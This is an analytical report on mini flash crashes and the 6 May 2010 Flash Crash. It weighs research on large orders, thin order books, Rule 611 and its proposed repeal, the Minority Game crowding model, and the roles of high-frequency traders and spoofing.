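| At least 0.5% | 57% | 60% |
| At least 0.8% | 40% | 45% |

In more than two fifths of the events, a single step was big enough to meet the 0.8% condition. They also saw support in the 67.85% figure, since a sweep order typically appears as one huge trade. The two groups largely agree that big orders ran through the order book but disagree about who sent them.

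These percentages are weak evidence that a human trader was responsible, partly because a large move in the best bid doesn't prove that anyone sent a large order. In the invented order book at the start of this report, a sale of 2,000 shares lowered the best bid from $100.00 to $98.95. If the buyers between those two prices had canceled their orders first, a sale of only 300 shares would have had the same effect.

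The whole-second timestamps add to the doubt. Braun and colleagues could not reliably match a jump in the best quote with the trade that caused it, or always distinguish one big order from several small ones that arrived almost together. They recommend repeating the analysis with millisecond data.

Even a genuinely large order can come from a program rather than a person, and sweep orders usually do. So a human trader could have caused roughly 60% of the events, but the result doesn't identify one in any of them. The body of the paper is more careful than the abstract and states only that all kinds of traders can cause such an event. That is a fair reading, and it counts against the view that mini flash crashes always need many programs.

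### When the book is thin

Henrichs and colleagues later repeated the analysis with better data, accurate to the millisecond for 2014 and to the nanosecond for 2021, and found the same basic pattern. Across all the years, including 2007 and 2008, between 40% and 62% of events contained a single change of more than 0.5% in the best quote, so the leaps were not just a product of coarse timestamps.

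But Henrichs and colleagues also added up the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved by 0.8%. The biggest leaps tended to go with small volumes, the opposite of what we would expect if unusually big orders caused them. Braun and colleagues would call an order "large" because of its effect on the price, so it may involve rather few shares. The leaps also came after the event had started, so Henrichs and colleagues doubt that the leaps set it off.

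Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a lack of liquidity. In their data the average spread began to widen before the event, which suggests that the order book was already thinning out. This seems to conflict with Golub and colleagues' finding that spreads were stable in the minute beforehand, but the difference may come from how the two groups measured time. Golub and colleagues looked at a full minute and smoothed their data over tenths of a second, whereas Henrichs and colleagues followed the last 400 updates before the event, which can go by very quickly in a busy stock. If the spread widened only a few milliseconds before the crash, the change would hardly show up in the smoothed data.

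A second measure of liquidity, based on how far the price moved relative to the number of shares traded, did not follow the same pattern as the spread. Henrichs and colleagues argue that this measure is meaningless at such short intervals because it mostly reflects the ordinary bounce between bid and ask. That is plausible, but their explanation then depends only on the spread and the trading volumes.

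The clustering of events just after the opening and the close also points to thin books, because traders are still adding orders after the opening and have begun to withdraw them after the close. Rule 611 applies only during regular trading hours, so a gap in its protection can't have caused the events after the close. Evening trading is still split among several venues, so an order can miss better prices elsewhere even without a special tag.

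Henrichs and colleagues argue that it "does not matter" whether high-frequency traders, other programs or people are responsible, since all of them can cancel orders and send market orders. They all can, but some have far more influence over the order book than others. If a few fast market makers supply most of the orders near the best price, it matters much more when they withdraw than when a private investor does.

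They also point out that the pattern stayed similar while the share of high-frequency trading changed. But by their own account, that share peaked during the financial crisis, and programs did nearly all the trading by 2019. None of the years they compare comes from a market run mainly by people. Their data include only the best quotes, so they had to infer the cancelations. They say that they can't rule out other mechanisms and that testing this one would require the full order book.

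### Progress Energy, 27 September 2010

Some sudden collapses have simple explanations. On 27 September 2010, shares in Progress Energy, an American utility, fell almost 90%, from $44.50 to $4.57. The fall was blamed on a wrongly entered limit price.

A sell order's limit price is the lowest price at which it can trade. With a limit of $44.40, an order to sell Progress Energy would have pushed the price down by ten cents at most, and any unsold shares would have stayed in the order book. With a limit far below the market, the same order keeps selling at lower and lower bids until it is filled or reaches its limit. The low of $4.57 looks like $44.57 with a digit missing, although that is only a guess.

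The mistake explains why the fall began, but doesn't by itself explain its size. The order book must also have had too few buyers between $44 and $5 to absorb the order. It therefore helps to separate the trigger, which starts a price move, from the amplification, which makes the move larger than one would expect from the trigger alone.

A simplified formula shows how the two combine:

price change ≈ Q ÷ D

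Q is the number of shares sold, and D is the depth of the book, measured here as the number of shares that buyers want per dollar of price. An order to sell 2,000 shares lowers the price by about a dollar if the depth is 2,000 shares per dollar, and so does an order to sell 200 shares if the depth is 200. The price record looks much the same in both cases, so the debate about large orders was hard to settle from prices alone.

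Braun and colleagues emphasized Q, while Henrichs and colleagues found that a low D was usually more important. The argument about Rule 611 also concerns D, because a sweep order can trade only against the depth of the book it is in, even if many buyers are waiting elsewhere. Both Q and D can change during the event. When other traders see the price fall, they may cancel their orders, which reduces D, or start selling too, which increases Q. Either response pushes the price down further and can prompt more traders to do the same, so a small trigger can have a very large effect.

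The distinction also affects what a mini flash crash could warn of. A mistyped price is an accident at one firm, and there is little reason to expect more of them before a market-wide crash. But a shortage of buyers can affect many stocks at once. If trivial mistakes began to cause larger falls than before, that would be a reason to worry about the whole market.

The remedies also differ. A broker can catch a wrong limit price by comparing it with the current market price before sending the order. That check doesn't fix a thin book, so the next careless or impatient seller will face the same shortage of buy orders.

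### Where Rule 611 stands in late 2026

Rule 611 is still in force, but probably not for much longer. On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal it, together with a related restriction on quotes that match or cross another exchange's prices. The agency argues that the rule has raised costs and helped to split trading among too many exchanges. Seventeen exchanges now trade these stocks, up from eight in 2005 (excluding Nasdaq, which became an exchange in 2006). The SEC also considers the rule unnecessary because brokers must already seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers.

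The public had until 17 August to comment, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), a law firm's briefing. In October the SEC's trading director, Jamie Selway, said the end of the rule was "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027. By then the agency had reviewed about 1,200 comments, according to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026), an investment newsletter. Lyudvig's trade press article that month, *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026), also said changes were expected in early 2027.

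Repeal could make mini flash crashes more or less likely. Traders would no longer have to take the best quotes on other exchanges before depleting one exchange's order book, which should make crashes on a single exchange easier to cause. But orders might also move to the largest exchanges and make their books deeper. According to Gayed, the SEC expects no significant change in the average quality of prices for small investors' market orders, but admits that some orders could do worse. Mini flash crashes would barely affect that average because they involve so few trades.

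Repeal would also make the effect harder to study. The SEC notes that its regulations would no longer define intermarket sweep orders, so exchanges would have to redefine the term or drop it. If they dropped it, researchers would lose the tag that Golub and colleagues used to classify their events.

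## Does trading change in kind below human reaction time?

Sweep orders and thin order books explain individual mini flash crashes, but Johnson and colleagues argued that trading across the whole market changes abruptly at a time scale of about one second. In their account, people and programs set prices together over longer periods, in a "mixed phase". Over shorter periods, people are too slow to take part, and the market enters an "all-machine phase" in which programs crowd into the same trades and sudden jumps become common. The preprint appeared in February 2012, and *Scientific Reports* published a version in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

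In *Brave new world* (2012), a longer account of the theory for the British government's Foresight project, Johnson and Zhao argue that trading below a second differs in kind from slower trading, and that standard calculations of financial risk therefore fail at that speed. The claim is surprising because price charts look much the same at most time scales. Without labels on the axes, a chart of monthly prices is hard to tell from a chart of weekly ones.

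### The power-law test

The main evidence is the sizes of the events. Price changes over periods longer than a second roughly follow a power law, the formula used earlier to link the number of large moves to volatility. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. With the usual exponent of 3, moves above 2% are an eighth as common as moves above 1%, and moves above 4% are an eighth as common as moves above 2%. Johnson and his co-authors looked for the duration at which this pattern stops holding.

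They judged the fit by a p value. To calculate one, researchers usually find the power law closest to the data and measure the largest gap between the two. They then draw many artificial samples of the same size from that power law and measure the gap in each. The p value is the share of artificial samples that fit at least as badly as the real data. A value near 0 means a power law is implausible, and a high value means the data are compatible with one.

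Johnson and colleagues fitted a power law to the longest events, then repeated the fit as they gradually lowered the minimum duration. The p values were near 1 when all the events lasted more than a second, but the fit broke down when the minimum reached about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. For events longer than a second, Johnson and Zhao give p values of 0.974 for falls and 0.912 for rises. They found no evidence of a power law among the shorter events.

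According to the preprint, the gap between 650 and 950 milliseconds arises because most traders own stocks, so a sudden fall alarms them into acting as fast as they can, while a sudden rise calls for no hurry. It also notes that 650 milliseconds matches its estimate for the chess grandmaster. But that estimate covers only the time needed to notice a threat, and a trader can't influence a fall just by noticing it. Reacting brings the total to about a second, and the order must then reach the exchange before the fall ends. If human reactions caused the break, it should come at a second or later for both falls and rises.

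### Is the break real?

A more serious problem is that few events lasted long. Johnson and Zhao report about 2,000 events that lasted between 100 and 200 milliseconds, and roughly a tenth as many that lasted between 900 and 1,000. If the decline continued, fewer than 1,000 events would have lasted between 1 second and the 1.5-second limit.

The p value depends heavily on the number of events in the sample. A sample of 200 events from a true power law typically differs from the curve by around five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by less than one. If the real distribution differed from a power law by two points at every duration, it would pass the test when the sample held only the long events and fail once the sample included thousands of short ones. Lowering the minimum duration always makes the sample larger, so the p value could drop from near 1 to near 0 without any change in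 how people or programs trade.

Johnson and Zhao ran other tests that partly answer this objection. They grouped the events into separate ranges of duration and compared the sizes in each group. The sizes of events lasting more than one second had little in common with those of events a few hundred milliseconds under a second. Small samples make such differences harder to detect, so this is better evidence that long and short events differ. But the size distributions shifted gradually from one duration to the next, so the tests don't show a sudden break. Longer events were also larger on average, which Johnson and Zhao attribute partly to their having more time to grow.

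The event filter probably produced another of their signs of a transition. They compared the event durations with a lognormal distribution, a standard skewed curve, and took a large departure from it as evidence of a change near one second. But they had already discarded every event longer than 1.5 seconds, so the share of events that outlast a given time must fall to zero at 1.5 seconds. This pulls the data away from the lognormal curve as durations approach that limit.

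The filter may also explain why short events are so common. A single tick in the opposite direction ends a run, and the longer a run takes, the more chances other traders have to cause that tick. If reversals ended a quarter of the surviving runs every 100 milliseconds, events of 900 to 1,000 milliseconds would be a tenth as common as events of 100 to 200 milliseconds. Johnson and Zhao found this same ratio, which could arise without any special threshold at human reaction time.

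Timestamps are a less likely explanation. Nanex's seem to have been accurate only to 25 milliseconds here too, since both events the preprint illustrates lasted exactly that long. In one, a stock with the ticker ABK fell 14% in 20 downticks. Timestamps this coarse can't show whether that took five milliseconds or 40, but they can easily distinguish 650 milliseconds from 950.

Market rules are harder to dismiss because two of them operated on roughly the right time scale. Rule 611's exception for recent prices lets an exchange disregard a new quote elsewhere for up to a second. The New York Stock Exchange, where 59% of the events in Golub and colleagues' sample occurred, also suspended automatic trading in a stock when its price moved too far, usually by 1% to 5%. These pauses lasted from a fraction of a second to a minute or two. Either rule could make events of about a second differ from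 shorter ones, regardless of who was trading, but neither obviously explains why the change comes at different durations for falls and rises.

Johnson and colleagues doubted that a faulty rule was to blame, because falls and rises were about equally common. That is a good argument against blaming rules that apply only to falling prices, such as restrictions on short selling, but not against blaming sweep orders or trading pauses, which work in both directions.

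### The crowding model

The proposed explanation for the break is a version of the Minority Game, a model in which players win by being in the smaller group. Johnson and Zhao use an example to show why the model might apply to short-term traders. A trader with 100 units of cash orders a share priced at 10. Most others are selling, so the price drops and the order goes through at 9. The trader then sells at 10, when most others are buying, and ends up with 101. Someone who sided with the majority both times would have bought at 11, sold at 10 and ended up with 99.

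In the model, N agents, who may be people or programs, watch the same record of the last m price moves, with 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. A strategy specifies whether to buy or sell after each possible record. If m is 2, there are four records (00, 01, 10 and 11) and 16 possible strategies. Many of these are nearly alike, so the theory uses a reduced set of 2^(m+1) strategies, in this case eight. Any two strategies in the set differ on either half of the records or all of them. *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, an earlier paper on the theory, reports that this simplification hardly affects the size of the fluctuations.

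Each agent receives a few strategies at random, and the game then repeats the same steps:

- Each agent picks whichever of its strategies has the best recent score, and sits out if none has done well enough.
- The active agents buy or sell simultaneously, and the price moves in proportion to the number of buyers minus the number of sellers.
- Strategies that called for the minority side gain a point, and the others lose one.
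- The latest price move joins the record and the oldest drops out.

The agents don't communicate, but those using the same strategy act as a crowd. How much crowding there is depends on the ratio of strategies to agents:

η = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

When η is below 1, there are fewer strategies than agents, so many agents have to act alike. When it is well above 1, most agents have a strategy to themselves. Johnson and colleagues associate the crowded case with trading below a second. A program that must respond within milliseconds has to be simple and can't consult much past data, so m is small. "There are relatively few things that an ultrafast algorithm will do," Johnson said in The Register's *robot bankers crippled the global financial system* (2013). In slower trading, people add variety and can override their programs. Johnson and Zhao add that trading firms hire from the same pool of people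 and send them to the same conferences, so they may adopt the same algorithm without knowing it.

In the model, a crash is a loop in which selling leads to more selling. Suppose m is 3, the last three moves were falls, and the most popular strategy is to sell after 000. The traders using it sell, the price falls, and the record is still 000, so they sell again. The strategy loses a point each time for being on the majority side, until it loses its lead and the traders switch to other strategies. The length of the crash therefore depends on how large a lead the strategy had at the start. If each step takes two milliseconds, a lead that lasts 20 steps produces a crash of 40 milliseconds. A similar loop at 111 can make the price rebound.

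### Fluctuations among 101 agents

The model's formulas give σ, the standard deviation of the difference between the numbers of buyers and sellers, and therefore of the price move at each step. If 101 agents each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, σ is √101, or about 10. If 100 agents act in ten groups of ten and each group tosses one coin, σ is 10 × √10, or about 32. Crowding can thus produce bigger price moves without more traders.

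In the crowded regime (η < 1), with two strategies per agent, σ lies between a lower and an upper bound:

σ_low = (N ÷ √3) × 2^(−(m+1)/2) × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1)))

σ_high = √2 × σ_low

In the uncrowded regime (η > 1), it is approximately:

σ ≈ √N × √(1 − N ÷ 2^(m+1))

All three formulas assume that nearly every agent trades at every step. With N = 101 and m = 3, there are 16 strategies. Dividing 101 by √3 gives 58.3, dividing that by √16 gives 14.6, and the last factor lowers it slightly to 14.5. The upper bound is 20.6. With m = 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and σ is 10.05 × 0.975, or 9.8. Other values of m complete the picture:

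| Past moves used (m) | Strategies | η | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 28.2 to 39.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.16 | 14.5 to 20.6 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.63 | 7.3 to 10.3 |
| 6 | 128 | 1.27 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 20.3 | 9.8 |

Reducing m from 10 to 3 makes the fluctuations about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large. The difference is greater in a bigger market, because quadrupling the number of agents at the same m quadruples the fluctuations in the crowded regime but only doubles them among agents who toss coins. Johnson and colleagues use this difference to explain why extreme events are so much more common at short durations.

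The market is calmest in the middle of the table, where some agents hold only poor strategies and end up doing the opposite of the crowd, cancelling part of the crowd's effect. The formulas are also least reliable in this region. At η = 1, the uncrowded formula gives exactly zero, while the crowded one gives at least 5.8. The formulas therefore can't establish how abrupt the transition is, which the model should explain.

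*Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* gives a σ of 5 for 101 independent agents instead of 10, probably because it counts the agents on one side rather than the difference between the sides. Only the ratios between values of σ are meaningful, since none is in dollars. According to the same paper, the fluctuations stay the same if random strings replace the real price record, so crowding in the model comes from everyone responding to the same signal, even one that contains no information about prices.

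### Adding different strategies

In their preprint, Johnson and colleagues propose preventing crashes by making strategies more diverse. Someone who knows little about the market could add agents with random strategies, which would reduce σ by up to 29%, towards its lower bound. Someone who knows which strategies are popular could add agents that do the opposite, which they estimate would shrink crashes by a factor of about ten. Someone who knows exactly how many agents hold each strategy could prevent the crash by adding a few well-chosen agents.

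The random method adds agents, which increases N and therefore σ, a drawback the preprint doesn't discuss. In the example with m = 3, adding 42 agents would cancel the entire gain, even if the market started at the upper bound and ended at the lower one. The stronger methods require information about trading strategies that firms keep secret. If the real problem is an empty order book, new programs help only by placing orders and leaving them there when the price falls.

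### What would distinguish the model from its rivals?

The model doesn't predict that the change comes at one second. All its agents act at the same speed, on each tick of a single clock. Johnson and his co-authors add the link to human reaction time by equating small m with short durations and large m with human involvement. The same formulas would fit a break at ten milliseconds or at a minute equally well. Johnson and Zhao acknowledge that the model's resemblance to the data does not prove the model correct.

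An ordinary order in a thin order book can also produce much of what the model explains, including rapid runs of trades without news and instant rebounds. Braun and colleagues point out that price jumps without news are common in general, including in markets where people trade. In most of the events they studied, one large step accounted for much of the price change, so they concluded that their results did not support the all-machine theory. But their timestamps were in whole seconds, so they could not test for a break at 650 or 950 milliseconds.

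Henrichs and colleagues add that most events happen when trading is thin and few orders are arriving. Fast programs then have little to react to, so a chain reaction among them seems less likely. Their timestamps were precise enough to repeat the power-law test, but they did not repeat it. Their data would suit the test well because people had almost disappeared from trading by 2021. If human participation produces the power law above one second, the break should have moved to longer durations or vanished by that year.

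The crowding model makes two predictions that its rivals do not. The first is that in a typical mini flash crash, many firms' programs should be trading in the same direction for the same reason. Checking this requires data that identify the traders, and The Register reported that a lack of access to confidential exchange data had hampered the team. The second is that it should be possible to predict how long a crash will last from the price moves before it. The preprint left that test to future work. A successful forecast would be much stronger evidence for the model than the power-law test, because earlier price moves give no sign of a mistyped order or a sudden gap in the order book.

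### Robots and students in Bristol

The closest thing to an independent replication is a laboratory experiment commissioned by the Foresight project. In *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* (2013), Cartlidge and Cliff tested whether people and programs stop trading with each other when the programs become faster. They ran 24 ten-minute markets, 23 of which gave usable results. Each had six students and six trading programs, and every student had a "shadow" program that received identical orders to fill. The programs normally paused for 0.1 to 10 seconds between actions.

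If people and programs mixed freely, about half of all trades would be between two people or two programs. The actual shares were:

| Program's sleep time | Trades between two people or two programs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% |
| 1 second | 54.2% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% |
| 10 seconds | 47.5% |

Only the fastest programs produced a share significantly above half. Cartlidge and Cliff regard this as tentative support for the theory. However, they describe the change as gradual rather than sudden, and call the result inconclusive until others replicate it.

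Even when the programs were fastest, more than two fifths of trades were between a person and a program. The programs' speed made no difference to how closely prices approached the theoretical equilibrium. The design made mini flash crashes impossible, because each participant could only buy or only sell, within strict price limits. Sleep time was also an imperfect measure of speed, because a new order or trade woke the programs early. The experiment suggests that fast programs trade with one another somewhat more than would be expected by chance, but it doesn't test whether this makes prices jump.

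### Delayed data

Johnson returned to the subject in *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017), after US regulators allowed a new exchange to slow all its orders by 350 microseconds with a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. He again describes trading at timescales below a second as done entirely by machines, but he reports no new test of the break and does not respond to the sweep-order explanation. He had called for better data in 2012, and here he asks that academics be given access to exchange records accurate to the microsecond.

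Johnson's new example is half a second of trading in Suncor, an energy company. Three batches of delayed trade reports reached the public feed, each a few milliseconds before a sharp change in the price. He suggests that programs relying on the slower feed treated each batch as a burst of new activity and quickly traded on it. This explanation still involves many programs responding alike, but here the trigger is a fault in their shared information. If trades reach the public feed late and in batches, an event's duration in those records may also differ from its duration on the exchange, which is a problem for the original power-law test because it sorts events by duration.

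## Was the crash of 6 May 2010 the same thing on a larger scale?

In a mini flash crash, sell orders run through an order book with too few buyers. The Flash Crash ended the same way in hundreds of order books, but took about 15 minutes to reach that point. It also began in a futures market with only one exchange, where the sweep orders that Golub and colleagues blamed for mini flash crashes could not have contributed.

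### The official account

The staffs of the two US regulators gave their full explanation on 30 September 2010, in the second document of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The explanation begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 at the time. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect a portfolio against a general fall.

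Buyers had been leaving the E-mini's order book all day. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official about the investigation, gave the number of contracts that buyers wanted at all prices together:

| Time in New York | Contracts wanted |
|---|---|
| Start of the day | about 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | under 50,000 |
| 2:40 p.m. | 15,000 |
| About 2:45 p.m. | about 1,000 |

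The orders closest to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon, and the bid-ask spread stayed narrow even while the price fell fast. A trader who looked only at the best quotes would have noticed little wrong with the order book.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed and calls the order large but unremarkable. The regulators' staffs, however, found that it was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. A program carried out the sale, with instructions to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

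Under this rule the program sold faster as trading grew busier. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found from the exchange's confidential records that traders had exchanged about 99 contracts a second on the three previous days. At that pace the program would have sold some 530 contracts a minute and finished in about two hours and 20 minutes, but it finished in 19 minutes.

Part of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, who bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each resale counted as volume, so it increased the program's next batch. A simple formula shows how strong this feedback can be:

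S = 0.09 × V₀ ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

S is the number of contracts the program sells per minute, V₀ is the volume unrelated to its sales, and k is the number of times traders resell each of its contracts within the minute. If nobody resells, the program sells about 10% of V₀. With five resales it sells 20%, and with eight it sells 47%. Above ten, sales keep accelerating and never reach a steady rate.

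By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000, and slower market makers never more than 1,500. Most of the rest went to traders who seem to have bought futures and sold shares at the same time, because the futures had become cheaper than the shares in the index. Such trades, known as arbitrage, normally keep prices in the two markets close together, and that afternoon they also spread the fall in futures to stocks.

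Shortly before 2:45:28, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the price fell further. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when the next trades would move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the program still had more than half of its contracts to sell.

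Berman acknowledged that, given this timing, blaming the program had at first been premature. In his view, the order did its damage indirectly over several minutes, by changing how other traders behaved.

### The second crisis, in stocks

The most extreme falls in single stocks came after 2:45 p.m., when the futures were already recovering. That summer, the SEC interviewed the firms that had stopped trading. Many said they had hit internal limits on positions, risk or losses. Others did not know whether the prices on their screens were real, and they could not trade on faulty data. Even if the prices were right, these firms did not necessarily want to trade.

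Berman found Procter & Gamble's fall telling. The stock was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, when almost 500,000 shares traded. Nobody in the market had put up the roughly $25 million needed to buy those shares at a 23% discount, though the price rose by more than a quarter over the following five minutes.

Many private investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a stock falls to a chosen price. The general decline triggered these orders just as the buyers were disappearing. The consulting firm Accenture fell from roughly $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Apple had been trading at about $250, but some of its shares sold for nearly $100,000 each.

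Exchanges later canceled nearly 21,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The trades were in 326 securities, of which 227 (70%) were exchange-traded funds and only 12 were S&P 500 stocks. Sales of Procter & Gamble at its low were not canceled, because the stock had fallen only 36%.

Exchange-traded funds may have suffered most because market makers work out a fund's value from the prices of the securities it holds. Once market makers doubted those prices, they had little basis for quoting the fund. Fragmentation may have contributed too. Madhavan, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that trading in the funds that traded at stub quotes was spread over many venues.

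### Delayed data, broken links and a spoofer

Nanex, whose data revealed the mini flash crashes, argued instead that quotes from the New York Stock Exchange had reached the public feed late but with fresh timestamps. The exchange therefore appeared to have the best bids after its buyers had already gone, and programs sent it sell orders that traded at much lower prices. Nanex also suspected "quote stuffing", in which a trader floods an exchange with orders and cancels them almost at once, slowing everyone else down.

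Some of the firms the SEC interviewed had noticed the delays. But most firms that supply liquidity took their prices directly from the exchanges, so Berman did not think late public data had driven them away. He also said the analysis did not support claims that high-frequency traders had caused the crash by quote stuffing or by setting off unstoppable selling.

The investigators were less able to judge brief events. They needed three months to assemble the stock exchanges' order books, and people who knew the data warned them that they could not reconstruct trading to the millisecond. They therefore worked mostly with one-minute totals, which Berman conceded might hide fleeting events. Such totals could easily hide a delay of a few seconds or almost any mini flash crash. The case against Nanex's explanation depends heavily on what the trading firms said about themselves.

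Nanex also disputed the role of the futures sale, arguing that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers, never selling directly to those already in the book. But Kirilenko and colleagues quote a finding from Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately with orders already in the book. Even an offer that waits in the book can depress the price, because other traders may see the extra supply or buy the contracts and resell them.

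Menkveld and Yueshen attribute the crash to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. While arbitrage works, someone selling futures also reaches, indirectly, people buying shares. Suppose futures buyers can absorb 1,000 contracts per index point, and buyers in linked markets can absorb the equivalent of another 4,000. A sale of 5,000 contracts then lowers the price by one point. If arbitrage stops, only the futures buyers remain, and the same sale lowers the price by five points.

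An article about their research in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices on different venues had moved apart just before the crash. The stocks in which this happened first were also the first to crash. That order fits the theory, but it also fits another, in which arbitrageurs stopped because prices had become too erratic to trust. The two economists call their evidence "suggestive".

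Of the explanations, this one comes closest to describing the Flash Crash as a mini flash crash on a larger scale. In the sweep-order example, a seller used up all the buy orders on one exchange while buyers on another were still offering better prices. Menkveld and Yueshen describe a similar separation between whole markets. Their explanation need not conflict with the official account, since arbitrage could have spread the fall at first and then made it steeper when it broke down.

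In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. The government said his large sell orders on 6 May had made the order book look more lopsided and contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

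Sarao's guilty plea does not show that he caused the crash. He used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed, and by the government's own timeline he switched off his main program at about 2:40, several minutes before the low. Economists who later examined the entire E-mini order book at millisecond resolution thought it highly unlikely that his orders were responsible. At most, his orders were one of several sources of selling pressure in a market that buyers were already leaving.

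### One book and many

The official account differs from a typical single-stock event in almost every respect except the last step:

| | Mini flash crash | Flash Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An order that is large for its book, sometimes a mistake | A $4.1 billion futures sale on an already nervous day |
| Assets | Usually one stock | Index futures, then hundreds of stocks and funds |
| Venues | Usually one exchange | The futures exchange, then the stock exchanges |
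| Duration | 0.4 seconds on average in Golub and colleagues' sample | 13 minutes down and about 23 back up, in the futures |
| Market makers | Often still buying on other exchanges | Many reduced their trading or stopped altogether |
| Recovery | Complete within 100 trades in fewer than 40% of cases | Nearly complete by 3:08 p.m. |

A collapse such as Accenture's looks like a mini flash crash. The fall took seven seconds, which is too long for the Nanex rule, but parts of it could have qualified, and such cases may help explain why the mini flash crashes of May 2010 were so severe. The crash of 6 May therefore contained mini flash crashes, but this doesn't show that it was the sum of them.

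The crash of 6 May 2010 is unlikely to have been just many separate mini flash crashes at once. If one stock in an equally weighted index of 500 falls by 10%, the index loses 0.02%. To lower the index by 5%, 250 of the stocks would have to fall by 10% at the same time. Separate accidents will practically never coincide like this, so a market-wide crash needs something that connects the stocks.

Arbitrage and shared reactions to alarming prices both provide such a connection, and so does the limit a trading firm sets on its total risk. Suppose a firm makes markets in 100 stocks and may hold at most $10 million of unwanted shares. If one stock crashes and the firm must buy $500,000 worth to steady the price, it stays well below its limit. If 50 stocks crash together and each needs the same support, the firm reaches its limit after 20 and cannot buy the other 30. It may even start selling to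 reduce its risk.

The length of the Flash Crash also gave people time to intervene. Some of the firms that Berman described decided it was more prudent to trade less or stop. The crowding model of Johnson and colleagues, in which programs alone drive the fastest price moves, can't explain a withdrawal that managers partly chose. The model could still apply to the rapid trading in futures just before the five-second pause.

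### Did high-frequency traders change their behavior?

Kirilenko and colleagues could follow all of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini. They identified accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions, using only data from the three days before the crash so that behavior on 6 May would not affect the grouping. They classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

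"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" compares the change in each group's holdings with the change in price, second by second, and tests whether the relationship was different during the 13-minute fall. It was different for the market makers, but the paper found no significant overall change for the high-frequency traders. By this measure, the fastest traders did on 6 May what they did on other days, which included refusing to hold more than a few thousand contracts, far too few to absorb the sale.

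However, finding no significant change does not rule out a change. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and an average over that period can hide what happened in the last few seconds, when these traders sold about 2,000 contracts into a nearly empty order book. The records also cover only completed trades, so they would not show a trader canceling its buy orders, even though the disappearance of orders is central to the official account.

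The evidence from the stock market was similarly mixed. According to Berman, 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of stock trading by value on 6 May, about the same as on the surrounding days. In the 15 minutes before 2:45, they went from neutral to net selling, as did the market as a whole. After 2:45, when buyers were most needed, the firms traded considerably less.

### Other crashes, other traders

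Studies of many smaller events can show whether any of this is typical. Researchers usually examine whether high-frequency traders supplied or demanded liquidity. A trader supplies liquidity when someone else trades against its waiting order, and demands it when it trades immediately against an order already in the book.

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, studied more than 45,000 of the largest ten-second price moves in Nasdaq trading. High-frequency traders on average supplied liquidity during these moves by absorbing other traders' excess buying or selling, and there was little evidence that they caused the moves. But the result held only when a single stock moved. When several stocks had extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders demanded more liquidity than they supplied.

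The researchers seem to have added this qualification in a later version of the study. FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* summarizes an earlier version, in which the researchers saw "a positive role" for high-frequency traders in steadying unstable markets. The summary doesn't mention a reversal when several stocks move together.

Desagre and colleagues partly contradict even the single-stock finding. Their results for mini flash crashes were ambiguous, but they found that high-frequency traders' net buying or selling made extreme price movements lasting 1.5 seconds significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover.

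A study of Paris stocks in 2013 was harsher still. The researchers identified 65 crashes and concluded that high-frequency traders had started about 70% of them. The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| Study | Data | Events | High-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini account, 3–6 May 2010 | The Flash Crash | No significant change during the fall |
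| Brogaard and colleagues | 40 large stocks on Nasdaq, 2008–2009 | The largest ten-second moves | Supplied liquidity in single-stock moves, demanded it in joint ones |
| Desagre and colleagues | 74 large, medium and small Nasdaq stocks, 2008–2010 | Mini flash crashes and 1.5-second extreme moves | Mixed, but worsened the extreme moves |
| Paris study | Paris stocks, 2013 | 65 crashes | Started about 70% |

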